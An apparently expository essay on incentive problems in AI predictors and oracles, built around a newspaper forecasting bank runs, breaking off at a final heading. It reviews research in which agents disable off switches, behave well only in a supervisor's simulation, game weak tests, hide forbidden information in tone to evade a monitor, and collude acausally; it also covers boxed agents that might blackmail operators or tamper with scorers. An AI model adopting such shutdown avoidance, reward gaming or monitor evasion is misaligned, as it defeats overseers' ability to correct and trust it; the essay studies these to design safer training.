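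Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, handle interruptions differently. Both estimate the total reward that follows from each action in each situation, and update the estimate after every step. Q-learning adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the best next action, even if the operator then forces a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken next, including a forced one. Its estimates therefore reflect which situations tend to end in interruptions, and it starts to avoid them.

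In the example Orseau and Armstrong use for their proof, an agent can earn a reward of 1 per step in a place where the operator may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step in a place where the operator never does. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first place is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes account of interruptions will choose the second.

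Q-learning still learns to choose the first option, as long as it keeps trying every action often enough. The operator therefore cannot interrupt with certainty from the start, so the proof lets the probability of interruption rise gradually towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They left open whether the same was possible for policy search, which looks for a policy with a high total reward without estimating the value of each action.

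*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that agents trained to maximise reward directly do take interruptions into account. In one test, a simulated agent crosses a grid where a supervisor may stop it unless it first disables its off switch. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or an evolution strategy, which is a form of policy search, disabled the switch, while those trained with Q-learning or the modified Sarsa did not.

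In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before a real task and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced agents that tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught them every time.

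Ignoring interruptions has a drawback. When the grid contained whisky that made the agent's later moves unreliable, the algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank it, because they also ignored its effect on their future actions.

These results protect a predictor less than they seem to. Q-learning and Sarsa differ in how they value the next action, but a single forecast has no next action, so the recorded score is the whole reward. If interruptions score zero, Q-learning will learn how often each report leads to a zero and favour 0.87 or 0.68, depending on the rule.

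Langlois and Everitt point out that the designers decide whether an algorithm like Q-learning treats an intervention as a change to its action or as part of the environment. The newspaper's developers could record an interrupted month as one in which the operator replaced the forecast with "no forecast". Q-learning would then estimate the value of reporting 0.8 from completed months only. This has the same effect as dropping the interrupted episodes separately for each question. It would remove the incentive in the example, but the scored months could still be unrepresentative.

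### Time limits and true endings

Reinforcement learning has another way to handle an episode that stops early. A simulated walking robot's episode may end because the robot has fallen over and can earn no more reward, or only because it has reached a 300-step limit and the developers want to start again. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for training such agents, calls the first ending termination and the second truncation.

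Pardo and colleagues argue that developers often confuse the two. If the task is meant to continue indefinitely, treating a time limit as a true ending teaches the agent that nothing after the limit has any value. Their remedy changes the number that training aims at after each step. If *r* is the latest reward, *γ* the discount on future reward, and v(s′) the estimated value of the state the agent has reached, the target is

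r, at a true ending

r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

With this change, a one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In a separate experiment, an agent was told how much time remained and earned no reward after the limit. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance.

Pardo and colleagues note that the method also works for other early stops that do not come from the task itself. An operator switching off a predictor is one such stop. Instead of recording zero, the developers could record an estimate of the score the predictor would have earned on that question. In the bank example, this estimate is −0.16 for an honest forecaster. It is the only substitute in the table that leaves the predictor with nothing to gain or lose from an interruption. The developers don't need to know the chance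 of a run to choose this number, because they can estimate the score from completed months during training.

However, the estimate has to be reliable. If the operator always interrupts forecasts above 0.9, there are no completed months to show how such forecasts would have scored. An estimate that is too favorable for those forecasts would reward the predictor for making them.

### Forecasting the shutdown itself

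The newspaper might ask the predictor whether its operator will switch it off this month. Suppose the chance is 0.3 whatever the predictor reports. A shutdown ends the episode early, so under the first three options the developers never compare the report with that outcome. They grade the report only in months when the operator leaves the predictor on, so the predictor scores best by reporting a zero chance of shutdown, even if it cannot influence the operator.

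Scoring the forecast anyway makes 0.3 the best report again, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the decision. But an operator who reads that a shutdown is likely may take this as a sign that something is wrong. In the notation of Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a shutdown is then a function of the forecast, for example

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The only accurate forecast is 0.4, which has an expected Brier score of −0.24. Reporting 0 lowers the chance of a shutdown to 0.2 and raises the expected score to −0.20, the highest possible. This makes the predictor more likely to stay on, but only because the operator was already more likely to leave it on than to shut it down. If the function were 0.3 + 0.5p, the same as the bank's straight-line response at a slope of 0.5, the predictor would score best by forecasting a shutdown with certainty.

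### Questions that outlast the scoring system

If a forecast is scored even after the predictor is shut down, the score doesn't depend on whether the predictor is running, but another system must keep running to calculate it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an automated system of this kind in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. It records a prediction, follows the outcome through a source chosen in advance, and then calculates the reward. They restrict the questions to outcomes that the system can check, and their safety argument assumes that nobody can manipulate the system.

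To score a forecast of next month's bank runs, the scoring system needs to keep running for only a month. If the newspaper asks whether the bank will fail within ten years, the forecast might never be scored, because the developers might abandon the project or run out of money before the answer is known. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the forecast has about a 35% chance of being scored.

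If a missing score counts as zero, the incentives are the same as for an interrupted forecast. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.8 and the scoring system has a 35% chance of surviving. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.24, compared with 0.68 if the system were certain to survive. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster would gain from the system's closure. As long as the forecast doesn't affect whether the system survives, honest reporting still gives the best expected score under both rules, because the same 35% chance applies to every report.

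A forecast could easily have such an effect, though, since an impressive or reassuring one might attract funding. Suppose a dishonest report would raise the scoring system's chance of survival from 35% to 45%. Under the quadratic rule, that report would have a higher expected score than the honest one even if it were wrong by up to about 27 percentage points. The possible closure of the project lowers an honest forecaster's expected score less on shorter questions, by 0.068 over one year compared with 0.44 over ten.

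## Does scoring only unread answers remove the incentive?

A forecast that nobody reads cannot frighten depositors, so the developers could score only the forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this design in 2017 (revised 2018) and called it a counterfactual oracle, because it chooses each answer as if nobody would read it.

Each month, the newspaper's predictor would give its answer, and software would hold it back. A random draw would then trigger an erasure event, perhaps one time in a hundred. If it did, nobody would read the answer, and at the end of the month an automatic system would score it against what happened to the bank. Otherwise the newspaper would print the answer and the predictor would receive a zero, however accurate the answer was.

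### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Let *F* be the quantity the question asks about, *o* the predictor's answer and *E* the erasure event. I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

I_E · S(F, o)

where *S* is a proper score such as −(F − o)². For a bank run, *F* is 1 or 0 and this is the Brier score. Printed answers contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

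P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The draw doesn't depend on the answer, so P(E) is a constant and has no effect on which answer is best. The answer cannot affect *F* in an erasure event either, because nobody has read it. The second factor is then

−Var(F | E) − (o − E[F | E])²

The predictor can change only the squared term, which is zero when *o* equals E[F | E]. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

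Suppose the chance of a run is 0.4 if the newspaper prints nothing and 0.3 + 0.5*p* if it prints a forecast of *p*. A predictor scored on its printed forecasts does best by forecasting that a run is certain, which raises the chance to 0.8. A counterfactual oracle does best by reporting 0.4. It also can't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts in the example where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate, because the chance of a run has only one value when no forecast is printed.

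### Which arrow is missing

In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues draw one causal influence diagram for each result of the draw. When the newspaper prints the answer, the report has an arrow to the run, but no arrow leads to the score, which is always zero. When an erasure event occurs, the report and the run both have arrows to the score, but there is no arrow from the report to the run. The path

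report → run → score

is therefore broken in both diagrams, at the second arrow in one and the first arrow in the other. The predictor would gain from influencing the run only in the months when it has no means of doing so.

A single diagram with the draw as a chance node would hide this. It would need both arrows, since each is active some of the time, so the path test would show a possible incentive. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues instead use a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. The copies share background conditions, but the answer affects only the actual world, and the score depends on the other copy, in which nobody reads the answer.

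This resembles the path-specific objectives of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, with "print nothing" as the default. But the newspaper actually prints nothing in erased months, so it doesn't have to estimate what would have happened under the default.

It also matters that the draw comes after the answer. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* discusses a closely related scheme, in which an evaluator rates a random sample of a system's answers, chosen after the system has given them. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot distinguish the cases used for training from the rest. A predictor trained on historical bank runs might behave differently once it detects that the newspaper is about to publish its forecast, but a counterfactual oracle has to give the same answer whether or not it will be scored. If it reported 0.99 to start a panic, it would expect a Brier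 score of about −0.59 in an erased month, compared with −0.24 for an honest answer.

### What the newspaper gives up

A forecast that would be exactly right if nobody read it can become wrong when people do. In an invented example, a counterfactual oracle forecasts a company's profit, and publishing the forecast changes the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would earn 100 without a published forecast, the oracle's best answer is 100, because it is scored only in an erasure event, when nobody reads the answer. If people do read that answer, the company earns 130. A forecast of 175 would have been accurate after publication, but training doesn't reward it because only unread answers are scored.

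The bank's depositors face the same problem. If the newspaper prints the counterfactual answer of 0.4, the chance of a run rises to 0.5. Heitzig objects that once someone has read the answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what readers believe (*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, 2026).

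Heitzig prefers an answer that is still correct after publication, but doesn't want the predictor to choose among several. He proposes reporting a range fixed by a mathematical rule. Under a mild assumption about how readers respond, the range runs from the chance of the event when the predictor gives no information to the fixed point reached by repeatedly updating the forecast. In the bank example, it would be 0.4 to 0.6. He notes that ranges are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule, so this would not be a simple change to the developers' score.

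The counterfactual answer is at least easy to interpret. Readers learn how much danger the bank was in before anyone published a forecast, which may be what they wanted to know. If few people react to the forecast, publishing it also changes that risk very little. But the newspaper gets no warning under this design when publication changes the risk a lot.

The other drawback is slow learning. With one monthly question and a 1% chance of erasure, the developers would get a score about once every eight years. Erasing half the answers would provide far more training data, but would leave the newspaper without a forecast about half the time. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe the training as expensive and time-consuming, and add that it gives up some chances to learn useful information. Slow learning would be less of a problem for a predictor that answers thousands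 of questions a month, since erasing even 1% of the answers would provide a steady supply of scores.

Instead of erasing answers, developers could ask the predictor to assume that its answer will be erased. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early paper on Scientist AI, suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output is immediately deleted. It warns that if the assumption contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid. When answers are really erased, nobody can use them, but predictions are regularly tested in cases where the assumption is true. The paper also suggests asking a second copy of the system whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm, which could help the newspaper decide whether to print 0.4.

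### The same idea as ordinary machine learning

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the design has three essential parts. The first is supervised training, in which software compares each answer with a correct label that the answer did not influence. The second is online learning, in which training continues while the system is in use so it can adjust as the world changes. The third is the random selection of training episodes. On this reading, "erasure" only means that an episode was randomly selected for training.

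Developers who keep training a deployed model on a random sample of new cases already do most of what the proposal requires. They would only have to hide the sampled answers until they have the correct labels. They could also start with historical data and use the erased episodes to keep the predictor up to date. However, Wei Dai warns that the predictor might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a change.

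Christiano had asked whether the design needed a reward at all, or whether a system that simply predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a sequence predictor is enough. The system receives a history *h* of past observations and its own past predictions. Whenever an erasure occurs, the history also records a special symbol, *e*. The system's task is always to give the best prediction of the next observation as though *e* had just appeared, whether or not an erasure will really follow. If nothing leaks, then for any two predictions *p* and *p′*,

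P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′)

so the prediction cannot affect what it describes. The outcomes of months with a printed forecast stay in the history, so the predictor can still use them as evidence about the bank.

Armstrong also suggests comparing the predictor's output with and without the assumption of erasure. In the bank example, it would predict 0.4 with the assumption, while the only self-confirming prediction without it is 0.6. The newspaper would see from the difference that its forecast could affect the outcome. But without the assumption, the predictor has to account for the effect of its own prediction, and where several predictions would confirm themselves, it would again have to choose one.

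### Asking again after an erasure

The derivation assumes that depositors see no forecast in an erased month. But an editor with an empty column may ask for the forecast again. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and therefore to repeat any that go unanswered, perhaps in other words.

Suppose the editor asks again after every erasure and prints the second answer. The system then scores the first answer against a month in which depositors did read a forecast. If the predictor treats the second answer as fixed, its best first answer is the probability that results from printing the second, and the first and second answers match only at 0.6. If the predictor accounts for the fact that it will answer the same question the same way both times, its best answer is 1, as it would be if the developers scored its printed forecasts.

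The editor might consult a different predictor instead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version of this scheme in which the oracle plans its answer inside a model of a world where people see a blank screen. The paper repeats Armstrong and O'Rorke's warning that if people in that world routinely consult a second oracle, the first oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use.

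The newspaper could promise to leave the column empty. It could also fill it with something that doesn't depend on an advanced predictor, such as the average frequency of past bank runs. Rubi and Johannes similarly suggest replacing the oracle's answer with the output of a simpler oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The predictor would then forecast a world more like the real one, in which people get some forecast and have less reason to look for another.

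### Several oracles at once

A developer who scores only unread answers cannot control what other developers publish. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own prediction, but knows that people will see the other's. If one oracle's prediction is not a fixed point, the other will predict its consequences and the first will have to respond, so only fixed points are stable.

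When two newspapers' erasures rarely coincide, each predictor is nearly always scored in a month when depositors have read the other paper's forecast. If depositors react to that forecast as before, both predictors settle at about 0.6, although a counterfactual oracle alone would have reported 0.4. If there are several fixed points, the predictors could settle at a calm or an alarming one. Neither predictor has an incentive to push the bank towards a run, because its own printed answer never affects its own score, but together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

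Cooperation between the two predictors would be worse. If both always report 1, each expects a Brier score of about −0.20, compared with −0.24 when both report 0.6. Together they have the same incentive as one predictor scored on its printed forecasts. A predictor that cared only about its own score would not report 1, because when the other reports 1 and the chance of a run is 0.8, it does better by reporting 0.8. But two predictors that reason alike might each conclude that the other will make the same choice, and so report 1. Philosophers call this reasoning superrational, and they call it acausal trade when it leads parties to cooperate without communicating. Armstrong concedes in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that acausal trade would defeat the design.

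One remedy is to use the same random draw for every predictor, so that all their answers are withheld at the same time. Each would then be forecasting a month with no published forecasts. All the developers, including competitors, would have to cooperate. Rubi and Johannes consider asking each oracle about a world in which nobody can build oracles, but developers could not train on such questions because they have no way to find out the answers. They also point out that it is hard to decide which predictors to exclude, since markets and people make self-fulfilling predictions too.

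### Changing whether the erasure happens

The derivation treats P(E) as constant. If the predictor could change it, whether it preferred more or fewer erasures would depend on the sign of the score, as it does when developers record a zero for interrupted forecasts. Under the Brier rule, the predictor would prefer fewer erasures, because a scored answer earns at most zero and a printed answer always earns zero. Everitt and colleagues describe a version with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. In that version, a predictor that expects to be right more than half the time would prefer more erasures.

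A well-made random draw gives the predictor no way to act on either preference, but an editor could accidentally create one. Suppose the editor looks at each answer before the erasure and exempts any forecast of 0.9 or more, believing the public ought to know. Under the Brier rule, the predictor then does best by always reporting at least 0.9, because such answers never receive a negative score. The newspaper would print them all, and a report of 0.9 would raise the chance of a run to 0.75.

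Software should therefore make the draw, and delete or release the answer, before anyone can see it. The developers could also use utility indifference, which *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies to an agent's influence over the probability of an event. Instead of scoring a printed answer as zero, they would give it the score it would have been expected to earn in an erasure event, which is −0.24 for an honest report of 0.4. As with interrupted forecasts, this works only if they can estimate that score reliably.

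### Tampering with the automatic scorer

Even if an answer is erased, the scoring system has to read it first. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that this system is a physical machine that the oracle's output could affect. He argued that making the machine hard to hack leaves the developers with the same problem as confining a dangerous AI. Wei Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the answer only sits in a computer's memory until a simple program measures its distance from the label.

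Wei Dai's reply is persuasive when the predictor outputs a single probability. A number between 0 and 1 is unlikely to make a program go wrong, and the developers can reject anything else. A predictor that writes long text answers would be harder to score safely.

Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, would not optimise for such tampering, and that the danger would come from a network that had acquired the aim of lowering its recorded loss. Wei Dai replied that such a network would behave exactly like an honest one in every episode without tampering, so developers could not tell the two apart by their scores. He also noted that a network that aimed to make its answer match the label could try to change the label. Developers would therefore need a network that ignores any influence it has on the label, which he considered a rather unnatural kind of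 agent.

People outside the newspaper might also interfere. Wei Dai worries that an oracle could predict that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government or another AI, will take control of its training signal. Suppose the scorer gets its information about the bank from a website, and the predictor expects the bank's owners to seize that website and record "no run" whatever happens. Answering zero then gives the best expected score. Hiding the answer doesn't prevent this, because the predictor is correctly forecasting what the scorer will record.

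### When someone has to read the answer

Some questions have no outcome to score unless someone reads the answer. If the central bank asks which of several rescue plans would work best and the answer is erased, no rescue follows and there is nothing to score. Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is meant for such cases. People read its answers, but it can choose only from a limited set. A choice among 1,000 answers conveys about ten bits of information, which leaves little room for a message that persuades readers to release the system.

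Several such oracles could still each supply part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into small parts, so that they can check each answer independently before asking for the next. Armstrong's concession about acausal trade also applies to this design.

Limiting the number of possible answers does much less to reduce the influence incentive. In the example with several accurate forecasts, a predictor limited to one bit, reporting either 0.1 or 0.9, could still determine whether a bank run is likely.

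## When does scoring each episode separately remove the incentives?

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require their oracles to maximise only the reward for the next answer. Otherwise, an oracle might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together form a message that gets it released. Training meets this condition when developers credit each answer only with its own episode's score, which is called episodic scoring.

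Scoring each episode separately removes any reward for running after the current score is settled. When developers add up scores over many months, staying switched on changes the total. If the predictor receives only the January score for its January forecast, a February shutdown can't change that score, so the predictor gets no benefit from a forecast that makes the shutdown more or less likely.

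It leaves the incentive to influence January's own outcome. In the straight-line bank example with a slope of 0.5, the predictor still does best by reporting that a run is certain, because the panic happens before the month ends. (An interruption halfway through January can also still affect the January score, depending on what the developers record for it.)

### Three questions about one bank

Suppose the newspaper asks in January, February and March whether the bank will suffer a run that month. Depositors must give a month's notice before withdrawing, so no forecast can affect the month it describes. The chance of a run in January is 0.8 whatever the predictor reports. After a January report of 0.8, the chance is 0.5 in each of the next two months. After a report of 0.9, enough depositors give notice to raise it to 0.9 in both. Assume that the later forecasts are honest and have no effects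 of their own. The expected Brier scores in this invented example are:

| January report | January | February | March | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.66 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.35 |

If training maximises the sum of the scores, reporting 0.9 raises the total by 0.31. If each answer earns only its own score, reporting 0.9 lowers that score by 0.01 and brings no gain. The sums would be the same if the alarming forecast led the government to guarantee deposits and cut the later chances to 0.1, because the gain comes only from the bank becoming easier to predict.

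A summed objective can also reward changing how many questions people ask. Rubi and Johannes point out that a predictor maximising total accuracy would do best if people asked many easy questions in quick succession, and one minimising total inaccuracy would do best if people stopped asking.

### What has to hold

The developers must keep later scores out of the credit for the present answer, and a small leak is enough to spoil this. If the January answer also receives a fraction *w* of the February and March scores, reporting 0.9 is better whenever

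0.32*w* > 0.01

or when *w* is above about 3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives the next reward far more weight than that. Developers could also let later scores in by accident. The standard correction for time limits adds the estimated value of whatever comes next, so if they applied it at the end of January, the January answer would receive credit for an easy February.

The score also has to be final by the end of the episode. If the newspaper asks whether the bank will fail within ten years, the developers may not want to wait, and might grade the January answer by how close it is to the predictor's own answer in February. The January score then depends on what happens in February, including whether the predictor is still running to give a second answer, which could bring back the shutdown incentive.

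Rubi and Johannes consider defining an episode as a short period instead of a single question. If the score depends on forecasts still unresolved when the period ends, the predictor can gain by changing how likely the outcomes look. If it depends on forecasts that resolved during the period, the predictor can gain by affecting whether and how they resolve, including forecasts it made long before. A very short period might leave no opportunity for this, but would limit the newspaper to questions with quick answers.

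Overlapping episodes are risky for a similar reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two low-bandwidth oracles, each supplying half of an answer, could together deliver a dangerous message if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives. The problem goes away if the developers can score and terminate the first oracle before they start the second.

Scoring each episode separately removes the incentives only if nothing selects among predictors by their record over several episodes. Suppose the developers credit every answer correctly but run two versions of the predictor at two similar banks, and in April keep the one with the better three-month record. A version that reports 0.9 in January beats an honest one by 0.31. The same kind of selection rewarded the simulated recommenders for shifting readers' tastes.

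Even if the developers do all of this, scoring each episode separately removes the incentives only if the answer cannot affect the outcome before the score is final. In the example, the notice period ensures this. If depositors could withdraw on the day they read the forecast, the predictor could again improve its score by causing a panic within the month, and episodic scoring would not remove that incentive. The developers would then have to ask about outcomes that are already settled, withhold the answers they score, or physically isolate the predictor until its score is final.

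### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes the last of these routes. Its boxed myopic (short-sighted) agent is a reinforcement learner that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a response and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step earns zero reward.

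The agent chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards for that episode, so no change to the outside world can help it earn them. Cohen and colleagues express this with a causal influence diagram that has no path from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the room and this feature of the diagram.

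The agent still has incentives inside the room. Its rewards are never negative and are zero once the door opens, so it can gain by keeping the operator from leaving early. A predictor scored with the quadratic rule can similarly gain by preventing an interruption when interruptions score zero. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power within the room.

They also warn that a reassuring diagram is not enough to establish how an agent will behave, because the agent plans with a model of the world that it has to learn. One accurate model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, but an agent using the second might try to trick the operator into arranging, after leaving, for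 the memory to be changed.

Their solution is to favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells for this receives a prior weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. A model of the room alone should need fewer cells than one that also tracks the agent's effects on the outside world. If so, then as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good approaches 1.

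The result depends on Cohen and colleagues' assumption that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model does. Their empirical support for this is thin: among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. They also assume that the room leaks no information, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true world is among the models the agent considers. To satisfy the last assumption, the agent would have to consider so many models that nobody could run the algorithm.

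The theorem describes the agent's eventual behaviour, so an early version might still have dangerous beliefs. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Another objection is that the agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because operators can discover the error later and, in a new episode, ask the same agent for the best argument against its next proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that it could cause damage only through the operator, who can leave the room and do nothing. Leaving defeats an open threat, but it also means not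 using the answer, and an operator who does act on an answer may cause damage without knowing it.

The newspaper could not use this room for its monthly forecasts, because the operator would have to open the door to find out whether the bank had suffered a run, and opening the door ends the episode. The room suits tasks that someone can judge inside it, such as checking an argument. The counterfactual oracle achieves a similar separation for forecasts by keeping the answer hidden for the month.

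### What short-sighted training did to behaviour

The boxed agent is only a theoretical design, but *MONA* tested short-sighted training on working systems. In its two experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and the short-sighted method. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

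One experiment closely resembles the newspaper's three questions. The model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the task. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the task. Its recorded reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. Short-sighted training produced a lower recorded reward but better code. Both models tried this strategy during training, but only ordinary training gave the model credit for it.

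In the other, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the information in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The short-sighted model was unaffected, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

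The researchers varied how far ahead an agent was trained to look in a simulated grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could collect the reward twice by first blocking a camera with a box. Only agents with a horizon sufficiently longer than one step learned to do this. The one-step agents relied on an overseer's estimate of which moves would be useful later. As this estimate became noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

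These experiments show that removing credit for later steps can change what a system learns, at least over two steps and in a toy world. But ordinary training doesn't always produce the longer plan. In an auction game that the researchers left out of their main results, they expected ordinarily trained agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but ended up bidding to their limits, like the short-sighted agents.

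The drawback is that a short-sighted agent cannot learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognise the plan as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend their method for current systems, where they consider monitoring sufficient.

A forecaster probably loses less from episodic scoring. In the three-question example, it lowers the total score by 0.31, but the newspaper still gets the accurate forecast it wanted for each month. The loss would be larger if the newspaper wanted early answers that helped with later ones, such as a suggestion for what data to collect.

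### Reasoning about other episodes

Training that credits only the current episode (myopic training) does not necessarily produce a system that thinks only about the current episode (myopic cognition). Hubinger and a co-author draw this distinction in *Open Problems in Myopia* and add that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Even a system that wants only its own episode's reward may act for the benefit of other episodes.

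The post illustrates this with a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only reward from the current episode should press it. If it refused, it would be giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive system might when it behaves well in training so that it gets deployed.

But suppose the agent in each episode reasons like the one before. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it receives 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it receives 0. It therefore refrains, even though it cannot change what its predecessor did and gives no weight to its successor's reward. The same superrational reasoning could lead two newspapers' predictors to cooperate, but here it applies between agents at different times.

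Rubi and Johannes make the same argument about oracles. An oracle that considers only causal effects has no reason to improve the scores of its other answers. One that treats its choice as evidence about similar predictors might give a slightly worse answer to help another version of itself, because doing so would indicate that its earlier and later versions were also helping one another. In the bank example, a misreport of 0.1 lowers the February predictor's score by 0.01, while an alarming forecast from its January predecessor would have raised that score by 0.16.

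This version of the argument weakens if the February predictor can read what the newspaper printed in January, because it then learns nothing new about its predecessor's choice from its own. A predictor might still cooperate if it followed the general policy that would have served it best. Hubinger describes an agent with two buttons, one that gives it +1 and ends everything, and one that gives it -1 but gives its predecessor +10. If the agent suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, it may press the second button.

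An agent's uncertainty about which episode it is in could have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the original button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those agents expects to lose more than the 1 it gains by pressing, so it doesn't press. The newspaper could reduce this uncertainty by dating its questions, but a predictor might still be unsure whether it was in training or deployment.

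Aiming for myopia also leaves open what goal the system should have. Hubinger notes that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of never pressing the button. The post suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent never cooperates with its copies or doubts which agent it is. Ordinary causal reasoning has most of the required properties, but an agent that used it might have reason to modify itself to stop using it. The boxed agent may avoid some of these problems because it plans with only its most probable model of the world.

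Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoners by default, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the predictor answers. But this also means that a clever predictor that isn't a causal reasoner would give the same answers in training. In the comments on their post, one reader thought it obvious that oracles would be myopic by default. The reply was that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in the training pushes towards it and no existing test could confirm it. Another commenter was working on such a test for language models, based on a definition of myopia that not everyone accepted.

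## Which training procedures act on the incentive?

Even with episodic scoring, the newspaper's predictor could score best by causing a panic within the month. Whether it learns to do this depends on how the developers use the score to adjust the network. Suppose again that the chance of a run is 0.4 when the newspaper prints nothing and 0.3 + 0.5*p* when it prints a forecast of *p*. The only accurate published forecast is 0.6, and the highest-scoring one is 1. The table shows what four training procedures would produce in this example if they worked perfectly.

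| Training procedure | Does training reward influence? | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on months before the newspaper published forecasts | No, the outcomes were already settled | 0.4 |
| Repeated retraining on months with published forecasts | No, training treats each recorded outcome as fixed | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on published forecasts | Yes | 1 |
| Keeping the version with the best published record | Yes | The best-scoring forecast that any version makes |

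### The missing term

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score. For a single forecast, the gradient is the rate at which the expected score rises as *p* rises. A published forecast affects its expected Brier score in two ways, so the full gradient has two terms:

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) · f′(p)

The first term is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the chance of a run, with that chance held fixed. The second is the gain from changing the chance itself. For this bank, the first term is 0.6 − *p* and the second is *p* − 0.5.

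With only the first term, training moves any forecast to 0.6. With both terms, the gradient is 0.1 at every forecast, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 1.

Developers usually leave out the second term without deciding to. At the end of the month they have a recorded outcome *y* (1 or 0), and their software calculates the gradient of −(p − y)², which is 2(y − p). The software treats *y* as a constant, even if the forecast helped to cause it. Over many months, the average of this gradient includes only the first term.

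The second term can appear if the software contains a formula linking the forecast to the outcome, as it would if the developers trained the predictor on a simulated bank. They could then add a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes training treat a quantity as fixed, so that no credit is given for changing it. (Scientist AI uses a stop-gradient for this purpose.)

Training on fixed records can still teach a network to prepare for later predictions. When a language model predicts a text word by word, its calculations at one word also feed into its predictions of later words, so gradient descent rewards calculations that improve those later predictions. But the recorded words never change, so this training does not reward the model for making the rest of the text easier to predict.

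### Retraining on the effects of earlier forecasts

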